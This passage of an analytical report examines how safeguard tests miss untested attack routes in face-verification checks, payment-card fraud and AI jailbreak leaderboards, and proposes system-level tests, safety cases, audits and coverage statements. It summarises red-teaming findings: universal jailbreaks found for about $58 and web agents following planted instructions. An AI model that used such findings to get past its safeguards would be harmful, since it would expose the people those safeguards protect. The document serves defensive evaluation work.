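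Resold access is closer to an untested route. One of a developer's safeguards is controlling who may open an account, and a jailbreak test can't measure this because the tester already has access. Some buyers may want to hide who they are and others may just want a lower price, but the NCSC's statement doesn't distinguish between them.

### Card fraud after the switch to chips

The figures for payment cards are much better. The American payments industry moved from magnetic stripes to chips in the mid-2010s. Chips make cards harder to copy, but they don't stop someone from using a stolen card number to shop online. If fraudsters move when one route gets harder, fraud in shops should fall and remote fraud should rise.

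Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, used a Federal Reserve survey of card networks to compare 2015 with 2016. In that time the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. The table combines their figures with the remote fraud rate for 2015, which the Federal Reserve (2018) published separately:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
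| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |
| All card fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Some of the extra remote fraud came from growth in remote shopping, which was about 11% in these figures. Applying the 2015 fraud rates to 2016 spending removes that effect and gives expected totals of about $3.8 billion each for remote and in-person fraud. Actual remote fraud was $0.8 billion higher than expected, and actual in-person fraud was $0.9 billion lower. These differences nearly cancel out, as they would if most of the missing in-person fraud had moved to remote payments.

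However, counterfeit-card fraud, the kind that chips make harder, accounted for only about half of the drop in in-person fraud. According to the Federal Reserve, it fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion. We also can't tell from two years of national totals whether the same people committed both the in-person and the remote fraud.

Later evidence from debit cards is more mixed. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip Cards* (Hayashi, 2025) found no sudden jump in the remote fraud rate for non-prepaid debit cards after the switch, only a gradual rise over the following decade. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that even the counterfeit fraud rate didn't fall on dual-message networks, one of the two main types of debit network, which send the authorisation and the final payment separately. If counterfeiting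 on those networks was no harder than before, hardening can't explain why remote fraud grew there.

Remote fraud rates were still rising on both types of network between 2021 and 2023 (Hayashi, 2026, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*). Chips are unlikely to have caused this increase, because it came so long after the switch to chips.

The change was clearer in other countries. Doug King of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta looked at the United Kingdom, France and Australia, which all adopted chip cards before the United States. Remote fraud rose sharply in all three after they did so, according to Digital Transactions, a trade publication. Their later experience suggested that such losses ease over time, while new threats appear in real-time payments.

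The card fraud figures are better evidence that attackers switch routes than anything available for AI safeguards. In several countries, remote fraud rose after the industry protected in-person payments, and in the American totals the rise roughly matches the fall in in-person fraud.

### What studies of crime displacement found

Criminologists have studied for decades whether protecting one place just moves crime to another, and mostly it doesn't. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or less rewarding. Among the tests that looked for displacement, 26% found signs of it. About as many, 27%, found that crime also fell among people or places the measure didn't cover. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to estimate how much crime was displaced, and where displacement occurred, it was only partial.

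Reviews of policing reach similar results. In 2012, Braga, Papachristos and Hureau combined 13 studies of policing at crime hotspots and found that nearby areas also became slightly safer. For police work across larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* (2014) found no significant overall effect on nearby areas.

Offenders may decide not to move because finding a new target takes effort and an unfamiliar one is riskier. They may also overestimate how far the protection reaches, which would explain why neighbours sometimes benefit. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity after being thwarted. In the invented bank example, if 43% of the 900 camera attackers switched to injection, the better liveness check would still prevent more than a quarter of the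 successful attacks.

But most of this research is about crime moving from one place to another. Someone who switches from photos to injection is attacking the same bank in a different way, which criminologists call tactical displacement. Guerette and Bowers found 49 tests for tactical displacement, but judged that most of the evaluations were not designed well enough to measure it reliably.

One of the better studies, by Bowers and two colleagues in 2004, followed a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars more often got in through the front or by other ways, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. As in the row of the bank table where 400 attackers move, the defence is worth having even though many attackers change route.

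Researchers also found less-studied kinds of displacement in a larger share of the tests for them. In the 2009 review, tests found movement to another time of day or week in 36% of cases and to another kind of target in 33%, compared with 23% for movement to another place. Researchers may have tested for the less-studied kinds mainly where they already suspected them, so these percentages could be too high for crime in general.

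What keeps a burglar in one neighbourhood probably matters less online, where an attacker can switch routes without travelling and can learn from other people or buy a tool they built. Like card fraudsters, people who attack remote face checks want money and share methods, so the card figures are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the burglary studies. Someone who makes a single impulsive attempt to bypass a chatbot's safeguards may be more like the burglars who gave up for the day.

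### Did testing cause the hardening?

Even a perfect record of attackers changing routes wouldn't show why the old route got harder. The American card industry adopted chips to reduce fraud in shops, especially counterfeiting, not because of a ranking. Similarly, a bank that keeps losing money to people with printed photos has a reason to buy a better liveness check whether or not anyone publishes a ranking.

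NIST's ranking of liveness detection for face checks can't have started the move to injection, because NIST didn't accept entries until early 2023. iProov says it was warning about injected deepfakes in 2020, and French testers had to try injection from 2021. Laboratories had been testing products against the ISO/IEC standard since 2017, which could have encouraged vendors to concentrate on attacks shown to the camera. But showing that it did would require records of what vendors spent on defending each route, or of how well their products resisted attacks on each route over time.

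For language models too, the timing makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a leaderboard. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard in July 2026, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Developers would have had to respond to the ranking, and attackers to the developers, in only two months. Older benchmarks and the developers' own private tests could have had more influence.

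In content moderation, a platform may defend a route that benchmarks don't test, as X did when it suspended nearly all of one large coordinated network. X could see the abuse on its own service and didn't need a leaderboard to find it.

A ranking can lead companies to harden their products, as the American crash tests did. Researchers could find out whether safeguard leaderboards have the same effect by measuring resistance to tested and untested attacks before and after products enter a leaderboard.

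| Field | Attackers use untested routes | Harder tested routes moved them there | Testing caused the hardening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face checks | Supported | Plausible, but cheap tools and remote checks could also explain it | Not shown, and NIST's ranking came too late to start it |
| Content moderation | Supported | Not shown | Not shown |
| Language models | Supported for resold access; open models are mostly another target | Plausible, but price, capability and privacy could also explain it | Not shown |
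| Payment cards | Supported, for the route that chips don't protect | Fairly well supported, less so for debit cards | No, the industry wanted to reduce fraud |

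## How can a whole system be tested?

A system-level test starts from the attacker's goal. Someone attacking a bank's remote identity check, for example, may want to control an account in another person's name. A liveness test covers part of one route to that goal. The bank also needs to know about the other routes and how well its checks work together.

### Six steps for a bank

The bank could organise such a test like this:

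1. Draw the system's boundary. The bank includes its app, the software that checks faces and documents, the staff who review doubtful cases, and the process for recovering a lost account. It leaves out the passport office and the phone network.
2. List the routes to the attacker's goal. These include presentation attacks, injection attacks, forged documents, account recovery, and bribing or threatening a real customer.
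3. Attach a test or an argument to each route. A laboratory can test the liveness check. Nobody can threaten customers to see what happens, so for that route the bank has to argue, for example, that a limit on transfers keeps the loss small.
4. Give the testers a budget and let them adapt. They might get two people, four weeks and permission to switch routes whenever another one looks more promising.
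5. Score the final harm. An attempt succeeds only if the testers end up controlling an account.
6. Compare the results with real incidents. If a customer reports a fraud by a route that isn't on the list, the list was incomplete.

The list of routes matters most, because a route that nobody lists gets neither a test nor an argument.

A safety test for a language model has to cover more than the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm an output does depends on how someone uses it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information that shows whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider may be better able to stop the fraud, but a test of the model alone would not measure that defence.

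A test report has to state how many people attacked the system and for how long. If two people fail to break in over four weeks, that is better evidence of security than if they fail over one afternoon, but both results could be reported as "no successful attacks".

Scoring the final harm can greatly change a result. On the older benchmark in the web agent study, the undefended agent nearly always tried to follow the attacker's instructions but finished the attacker's task only about a third of the time. The lower figure is the better estimate of harm today, but a more capable agent with the same weakness would finish the task more often. A tester should therefore record both, as WASP, the benchmark for web-browsing agents, does. Only WASP's scoring is system-level, since its attacker is limited to planting instructions in web content.

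### Layers and routes

Suppose the bank's liveness check accepts 10% of masks, and its face comparison also accepts 10%. An attacker with a mask has to pass both. Of 1,000 attackers, 100 pass the liveness check. If the comparison accepts 10% of those, 10 get in, and the success rate is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

This is right only if the two checks fail independently. Suppose instead that 100 of the attackers have excellent masks that fool both checks, while the other 900 have poor masks that fool neither. Each check still accepts 10% when a laboratory tests it alone, but now 100 attackers get in. In general,

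P(passing both) = P(passing the first) × P(passing the second, for attackers who passed the first).

Testing the two components separately can't determine the last term. If each has a rate of 10%, the combined rate could be anything from 0 to 10%, and measuring it requires sending the same attacks through both checks. The US Department of Homeland Security's science and technology arm, DHS S&T (2022), warns that subsystems can interact in unexpected ways and cause errors across an entire system.

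Alternative routes don't multiply. Here are three routes into the invented bank, where each percentage is the share of attacks that a check accepts out of those that reach it:

| Route | Checks along the route | Attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask shown to the camera | Liveness 10%, face comparison 10% | 1% |
| Injected recording of the real customer | Source check 5%, liveness 80%, face comparison 100% | 4% |
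| Account recovery | Support staff 15% | 15% |

Multiplying the three results would give 0.006%, but that is the chance of succeeding by all three routes, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker who knows the system picks account recovery and succeeds 15% of the time. Someone who tries each route once, with independent results, gets in at least once with probability

1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.85 ≈ 19%.

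Suppose the bank buys the top-ranked liveness product, which accepts no masks at all. The attacker's best route, deceiving support staff, still works 15% of the time. If the bank had instead retrained its support staff until they accepted only 2% of false claims, the best remaining route would have been injection, at 4%. A liveness leaderboard can measure only the improvement in mask detection.

The table also shows that a component's error rate depends on the attack. The liveness check accepts 10% of masks but 80% of injected recordings, because a recording of a real customer shows a live face. Using the 10% figure for both routes would make injection look eight times less likely to succeed than it is.

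An attack with a lower success rate can still be the best one if it is easier to repeat. An attack through account recovery may require a long conversation with staff, while software can repeat an injection attack thousands of times. Testers therefore need to record how much time and effort each attempt takes, as well as how often it works.

### Safety cases

Some routes have test results and others have only arguments, so the bank needs a way to combine them. Engineers in nuclear energy, aviation and railways use safety cases for this. A safety case is a structured and substantiated argument for why the risk from a system is acceptable, as defined in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute.

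A safety case starts with a broad claim and replaces it with narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two steps, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. The bank's claim that attackers rarely take over accounts becomes one claim for each route, plus a side-claim that the list of routes is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. "The liveness check stops masks" becomes "the liveness check stopped 99% of the masks in the laboratory", plus a side-claim that the laboratory's masks resemble the ones attackers use. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

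A buyer who chooses a safeguard by its rank takes both of these steps without writing down either side-claim. Writing the side-claims down lets other people challenge them, which is the main attraction of a safety case. But the written claims can still be false. A developer could cover a gap in the evidence with a confident paragraph, and a reader who doesn't know the field might not notice.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template doesn't guarantee safety. In 2024 they thought that a complete safety case, covering every risk over the life of a leading AI model, was not yet feasible. In their own example, they argue only that a model isn't capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards. Once a model is that capable, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work, and needs evidence about each route around them.

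They also deal with attacks that nobody has thought of. For familiar kinds of cyberattack, the developer lists the most relevant risks and tests them. It may not be able to do this for unfamiliar kinds, so it commits to monitoring the model's use and the wider threat after release, and to revising the safety case when something new appears. The bank's comparison with real incidents serves the same purpose.

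### Audits and tests of the deployed service

The developer usually writes the safety case, so somebody else has to check it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify AI companies' safety and security claims, using deep access to the companies' unpublished information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware, information security, internal use of models and decision-making. They call it an "abstraction error" to judge all of that from a single component.

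An auditor with this access can check routes that no prompt can reach. For example, the auditor might discover that a filter that blocked every jailbreak in outside testing doesn't run on one of the company's other services.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for leading AI systems generally. At the second, which they suggest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

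An audit may still not test the whole system. Auditors who read policies and interview staff can learn whether a company follows its procedures, but somebody has to attack the system to find out how often attacks succeed. Auditors may also lack independence if the company they audit is paying them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, restricting moves between auditors and AI companies, and looking for other ways to fund audits. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would gain work if it were adopted.

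The least ambitious option is to test the deployed service, as FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis already do for closed models. Such a test measures how a model and its filters work together, so no one has to estimate whether they fail independently. A safety case could cite this test for attacks through prompts and an audit for several other routes of attack.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

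The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a test in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, that falls between a component test and a system test. It covered three parts of a remote identity check in separate tracks: matching a selfie to the photo on an identity document, telling genuine documents from false ones, and detecting presentation attacks. For each measure, DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal.

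The matching results below come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the document results from *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, and the liveness results from *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| Track | Systems | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
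| Selfie matching | 16 | 10 met all the thresholds, and 5 of these met the goals |
| Documents | 7 | 1 met the thresholds for both false acceptance and false rejection |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 met the threshold for accepted attacks |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 met the threshold for accepted attacks |

According to a vendor's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), DHS ran the passive products on samples it had already collected, but tested the active products, which ask the user to do something, with real users and the complete capture process. The active test therefore included the live capture that NIST's offline test left out.

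This difference makes it risky to conclude from the table that active products are better at stopping attacks. The vendors also chose different trade-offs. Identy.io's active product accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, just missing the 5% threshold. The best passive product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

### Did the rally test injection?

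DHS's RIVR rally probably didn't test injection attacks in 2025. Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* reports that the DHS announcement of the liveness phase describes fraudsters who use high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks and "other techniques", but doesn't mention injection. The rally measured accepted attacks with APCER, which counts presentation attacks. DHS could have added injection to the active track, which used real devices, but nothing in the announced scope suggests that it did.

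The identity company Incode, however, says the document track also tested liveness and resistance to injection, and that its product met the thresholds in each area. This is weak evidence that DHS tested injection, because liveness had its own track, and the reported measures for the document track were a system error rate, the share of genuine documents rejected and the share of false documents accepted. Incode's product also missed the threshold for false documents, accepting 13.79% of them, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

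DHS has since expanded the rally to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes, as Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. A deepfake can be shown to the camera on a screen or injected, so adding deepfakes to the test would not necessarily add injection.

### What separate tracks miss

Some attacks make part of the system irrelevant. Someone who presents a forged document with their own photo is live and matches the photo, so neither the liveness check nor the face comparison will stop them. Against this attack, the bank depends entirely on its document check.

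Suppose a bank combines a perfect face comparison with Identy.io's liveness product, which accepted none of the rally's presentation attacks. If the attackers' documents resemble the false ones in the rally, about 14% of the documents will get past Incode's document check, compared with 0.9% for Microblink's, the best in that track. The bank's liveness score would be the same with either document check. Part of the difference between the checks may come from the vendors' thresholds, since Incode rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and Microblink 3.15%.

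DHS did test combinations after an earlier programme in 2024, which had similar tracks. According to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026), the department evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, matching and liveness technology. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations (at most 30) met the targets for both security and ease of use. Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometric centre, said in Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025) that only 5% of the combinations let genuine users through at least 90% of the time.

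Layers multiply for honest customers as well as for attackers. If three checks each accept 90% of customers, independently, then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

pass all three. A vendor could fairly describe each check as 90% reliable while the bank turned away more than a quarter of its customers.

In the 2024 programme, the document checks were probably the main cause of the 46%. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median passive liveness system made no errors on genuine users and more than half of the matching systems matched people to their documents over 99% of the time. DHS didn't publish detailed results for documents.

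The 46% probably understates how well the remote checks that banks buy perform, because the median covers every combination of parts, including many that no bank would choose, and because a vendor can tune its parts to work together. SAIC also cites a study for the US General Services Administration in which the median system of five accepted 85% of genuine users. That study used different people and conditions, so the gap between 46% and 85% is only a rough guide. DHS tested the parts in separate tracks, so it presumably calculated the combined figures, which can miss interactions between the parts.

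The phone and the lighting are part of the system too. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, collected pictures of 634 volunteers on three models of phone and ran nine passive liveness products on them. They counted the products that rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone:

| Conditions | Products that met the 3% limit |
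| --- | --- |
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| An app takes the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical product that rejected 1.4% in office lighting would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

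The study included no attacks, but its results still matter for security. Howard and colleagues point out that an operator whose system rejects too many customers may feel pressure to loosen the settings. The product would then detect fewer attacks in every condition, including good light. A laboratory that tested attacks at the vendor's original setting would have tested a configuration the operator no longer uses.

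### Cost and repeatability

Testing whole systems is expensive. Howard and colleagues note that tests in realistic conditions cost more and are harder to repeat than tests on stored samples. SAIC lists cost, scarce expertise and limited access to realistic data among the barriers to testing identity systems for organisations that want to do so. It has a commercial reason to stress these barriers, because it recommends buying testing as a service and its own laboratory does this work. But the costs are real. Under the draft injection standard, testing a single product against one class of attack can take 25 person-days.

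The bank can save money by focusing its tests on the weakest route. Once testers find that attacks through account recovery work 15% of the time, it hardly matters whether masks work 1% or 2% of the time. The bank can rely on an existing laboratory result for masks and spend its own budget on account recovery. After it fixes account recovery, it can study injection next. This is cheaper than testing every part thoroughly, but a small company still couldn't afford to repeat it after every software update.

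Adaptive testers also never repeat a test exactly. Suppose one team breaks in, the bank makes repairs, and a second team fails. The repairs may have worked, or the second team may have been less lucky. The bank can save the first team's successful attacks and rerun them after each change to check whether those weaknesses are still open. But the saved attacks are static, so the bank still needs new attempts from time to time. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for audits, with thorough assessments at intervals, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. They want an audit's conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, which could happen within days or weeks.

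### Comparing products inside a system

A tester can't rank two banks' liveness products by testing each bank's whole system, but can partly solve this problem by keeping one system fixed and swapping only the product.

In the invented bank, the attacker's best route would succeed 15% of the time whether the bank bought a product that accepts 10% of masks or one that accepts none. The choice makes little difference to a well-informed attacker until the bank repairs its account recovery. At a bank with a stricter recovery process, the same two products might produce very different results. This dependence on the bank makes the test useful to each bank but inconvenient for anyone who wants a single ranking. A buyer choosing among 82 products, the number in NIST's liveness comparison, would still need a component test to make a shortlist.

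### The testers' skill

When a team finds nothing, the system may be secure or the team may be weak. One way to estimate how much a team missed is to hire a second team that works separately. Say the first team finds 10 weaknesses, the second finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the weaknesses, the total is about

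8 ÷ 0.4 = 20.

Together the teams found 14 different weaknesses, so about 6 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The method works only if the teams are independent and every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 6 is probably a minimum. The method also can't count weaknesses on a route that neither team had permission to try.

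### The system's own boundary

A system test has structural exclusions too. The bank's test doesn't cover the phone network, so its testers will never find a fraud that begins with an attack on a customer's phone company. An AI company has the same problem with a decomposition attack spread over several companies' models, because it can't include its competitors' accounts in its test.

Widening the boundary helps up to a point, but each addition costs money and may need another organisation's permission, so no system test can prove that its list of routes is complete. Goemans and colleagues treat completeness as a separate claim in the safety case, and expect developers to support it with outside assessments, including some from governments.

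The objection is correct, but a system test still has an advantage over a component test. A liveness laboratory tests only the product it receives, whereas the bank's testers decide what to include by considering what the attacker wants, so they must justify leaving out the phone network. If an attacker then commits fraud through that network, the bank can include it in later tests or stop relying on phone numbers to identify customers. But the bank will learn of the gap only after someone has lost money, and only if it can work out how the attacker got in.

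## How should a published score be reported and used?

Most buyers can't afford to test a whole system, so they rely on scores others publish. They often read about these in a news article or a vendor's announcement, which may leave out some of the limitations the tester stated.

### From NIST's report to the news

NIST clearly stated the limits of its 2023 liveness comparison. Ngan and colleagues described their conditions as "narrow" and wrote that this kind of software is a small part of a much larger field.

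The trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* that the best products can give businesses "confidence they are catching most spoof attempts", at least in laboratory testing. NIST's figures support that for impersonation at the camera, where the best program for each attack type missed at most 13% of attacks, but not for a business whose attackers inject pictures. The article doesn't mention injection. It also presents a perfect score on "presentation attack type 6" as encouraging, without explaining that type 6 was people wearing protective masks, such as surgical masks.

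ID R&D had an entry that caught every ordinary photo. Its chief security officer spoke of "near-zero error rates" in the company's announcement, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. That was accurate for photos, but the same entry missed 42% of the attacks of each of two undisclosed types. ID R&D also published a set of questions and answers that included most of NIST's limits:

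| Limit | NIST's report | News article on the results | ID R&D's announcement, as quoted | ID R&D's questions and answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No injection attacks | Yes | No | No | Yes, but a later line conflicts |
| Passive software only | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| No live capture | Yes | "Laboratory testing" only | No | Yes |
| Every program did badly on some attacks | Yes | No | No | No |

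The conflicting line says that both physical and digital attacks were in scope. "Digital" may refer to photos shown on a tablet, which NIST calls digital photos. The company wasn't hiding the limits, and Biometric Update's article mentioned the questions and answers. But someone who read only the quotation wouldn't have learned about the limits.

Summarising results as ranks, as one vendor did, also loses information. ID R&D averaged each entry's ranks across all the impersonation tests and came first with 4.0, well ahead of Kakao's 9.9. In the table behind this average, ID R&D's entry ranks fifth on one undisclosed type and tenth on another. These are the two types it did badly on, but the ranks don't show how large its errors were.

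Another vendor, Alice Biometrics, said that silicone masks, photo prints and replays together make up 98% of attack attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. A buyer would need to know whether that means 98% of presentation attacks or of all attacks, and who counted them. If the count came from products that can't detect injection, it would miss most injection attacks, however common they were.

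### A result from 2026

Paravision (2026) announced that its product was the only passive one to meet every liveness threshold in the DHS rally. It described the three classes of presentation attack in the test, gave its error rates, and noted that the result was not a DHS endorsement. It also concluded that high-security passive liveness detection is "achievable at scale".

The announcement doesn't mention injection. It also says the test took place under "real-world operational conditions", although DHS ran the passive products on samples it had already collected. It describes Paravision's product as about ten times faster than the best active one, at 2.3 seconds against 23. But according to Biometric Update, DHS timed only the software for passive products and the whole transaction for active ones. Passive checks are probably quicker for customers, but these two numbers don't show by how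 much.

Biometric Update's own article was more cautious. It said only one other passive product came close to being effective in the kind of scenario the rally was meant to test. It didn't mention injection either.

DHS could have made this omission less likely by saying, when it announced the liveness phase, that the phase excluded injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* described the phase as focusing on presentation attacks, so a vendor that copied this description word for word would still have left injection out. Testers therefore need to state what they excluded as well as what they tested.

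DHS also published the results under aliases, and vendors could then reveal which product was theirs. Vendors with good results have the most reason to come forward, so the public hears mainly about successes. DHS plans to name the products in the third rally (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*).

### Scores as floors

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes its ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". As with its Minimal Standard, a buyer learns more from a failure than from a pass.

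The reason for this asymmetry is that an attacker can choose any route, including the ones in the test:

success rate of the best attack ≥ success rate of the best tested attack.

Suppose a test finds an attack that works 30% of the time. Untested routes can only give the attacker more options, so the best attack works at least 30% of the time. If every tested attack fails, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0% for the best attack's success rate. Passing is still useful evidence, because it means those particular attacks probably won't work.

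This reasoning holds only if the tested product has the same protection as the one in use. Failing FAR.AI's test is strong evidence because FAR.AI attacked the developers' own services. Failing NIST's liveness test is weaker evidence about a bank that has other checks, such as a face comparison.

A buyer can therefore use a floor to reject products. Choosing between the products that pass requires evidence about other routes.

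People can read too much into a failing score too. A Russian information security site covered FAR.AI's results under the headline *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for $58") (Antipov, 2026). The $58 was FAR.AI's average cost of finding a universal jailbreak in any one of five fields, not necessarily the nuclear one. FAR.AI didn't test whether anyone could build a weapon from the replies, and it warned that its dollar figures are not market prices.

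Even a publisher's own announcement can leave out limits found in its technical report. FAR.AI's announcement said that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the report, however, the random search by Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Coverage statements

A coverage statement lists what a test includes and what it leaves out. Maple and colleagues think researchers can choose a benchmark's scope to suit their question, but that benchmarks used for procurement, release decisions or regulatory reporting must state why they include or exclude each attack and each category of harm, and what remains uncovered.

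MLCommons' own jailbreak benchmark only partly meets this rule. The paper lists the excluded attack routes with reasons, but MLCommons keeps the specific attacks secret, so outsiders can't check why each one was included.

The publisher also has to get the statement to people who never open the report, and one way is to set rules for quoting scores. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* already control how companies may quote a grade from its general safety benchmark. A company must state the language, benchmark, version and system, and the date it retrieved the result. It may not publish practice results or compare its grade with a score from another organisation's benchmark. However, the guidelines don't require it to mention what the benchmark excludes. MLCommons could add a short phrase to the required wording, such as "tested with single prompts only".

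Test laboratories already report some of the necessary details. iBeta's *RealSense PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) lists the standard, the software version, the camera, the computer's operating system and the eight days of testing. A buyer can use these to check whether the result applies to the product on offer.

Here is a coverage statement for an invented liveness product:

| Field | Entry |
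| --- | --- |
| Product | FaceCheck 4.2, in the vendor's Android app, at the default threshold |
| Date | Tested 2–20 March 2026; valid until the next major version, or for one year at most |
| Routes tested | Presentation attacks with printed photos, screens and silicone masks |
| Result | Accepted 3% of attacks of the worst type; rejected 2% of genuine users |
| Attacker's budget | Two testers for 15 working days, with $2,000 for materials; they could change their attacks after each attempt |
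| Routes excluded | Injection, forged identity documents, account recovery |
| Reason | The laboratory had no equipment for injection; the other two routes don't pass through this product |
| Who covers the remainder | Injection: a second laboratory, by June 2026. Documents: the bank's document supplier. Account recovery: the bank. Presentation and injection combined: nobody yet |

A buyer can use the reason for an exclusion to decide what to do about it. If the laboratory had run out of time to test one kind of mask, it could add that mask next time. Injection requires a different test, so the buyer has to find another laboratory or wait for the second laboratory's result.

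The last field is the easiest to abuse. A vendor could write "the customer" beside every excluded route without making sure that anyone tested it. The bank should ask each named party for its own test result. The entry "nobody yet" is useful because it identifies undone work that could go unnoticed across two separate certificates.

The date of a score matters because products and rankings change. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis notes that the results date from the launch and links to a live table. Vendors' press releases usually stay online without such a note.

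A table this long won't fit in a headline, so the vendor also needs a sentence that includes the main exclusion: "FaceCheck 4.2 accepted at most 3% of each type of presentation attack; the laboratory did not test injection." A coverage statement can still list only the attack routes its authors know about, and it doesn't help readers who look only at the rank.

### Does naming a gap help attackers?

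A list of untested routes could show attackers where to look, but the danger depends on how specific the list is. They would learn little from "The laboratory did not test injection," because researchers described that route in 2001 and attackers already use it. They also wouldn't learn whether the product is weak against injection. Publishing a working attack next to the name of a product it defeats would be much more dangerous.

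A bank might reasonably keep its own coverage statement private, because a criminal who learns that it has never tested its account recovery knows which bank to attack and how. The bank can show the statement to its auditors and regulator, while the vendor publishes one for the product.

NIST named every product and published its error rates. To discourage tuning, it withheld descriptions of the attack types that few developers could detect well, so buyers know less about those attacks than about the others.

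MLCommons made a different choice. For its jailbreak benchmark, it published each system's overall grade and Resilience Gap, but combined all the systems when it reported results by category of harm or type of attack. (It had withheld even the systems' names in an earlier release, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.) Nobody can recall a published result, so Maple and colleagues treated each decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the expected harm. For each category they asked:

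- how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be
- whether the content has any lawful purpose
- whether attackers mainly lack information or materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

They don't expect ever to publish results for individual systems on weapons of mass harm. They do expect to publish them for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts advised that such results would help organisations that respond to it. They are holding those results back for now because they can't yet give reliable margins of error.

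Keeping test items private also makes a benchmark harder to game. Gray Swan does this so that its items stay out of training data. A benchmark can still publish its scope, because a statement such as "we did not test agents" gives developers no test items to train on.

The case for openness is strongest for methods and error rates. Outsiders who can repeat a test can find its mistakes, and JailbreakBench, another benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to release them openly. Readers can tell that MLCommons' scores are rough only because MLCommons published its scoring software's error rates. It offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to what it has not published. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks, which is better than no review but not fully independent.

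Specific jailbreaks need a different procedure. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that AI companies should adopt cybersecurity's norms of responsible disclosure. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which shared its unredacted transcripts privately with the affected companies. Private reporting works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies already downloaded. It also can't replace a coverage statement, because an untested route gives the researcher no specific fault to report.

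### Do buyers and regulators act on scope?

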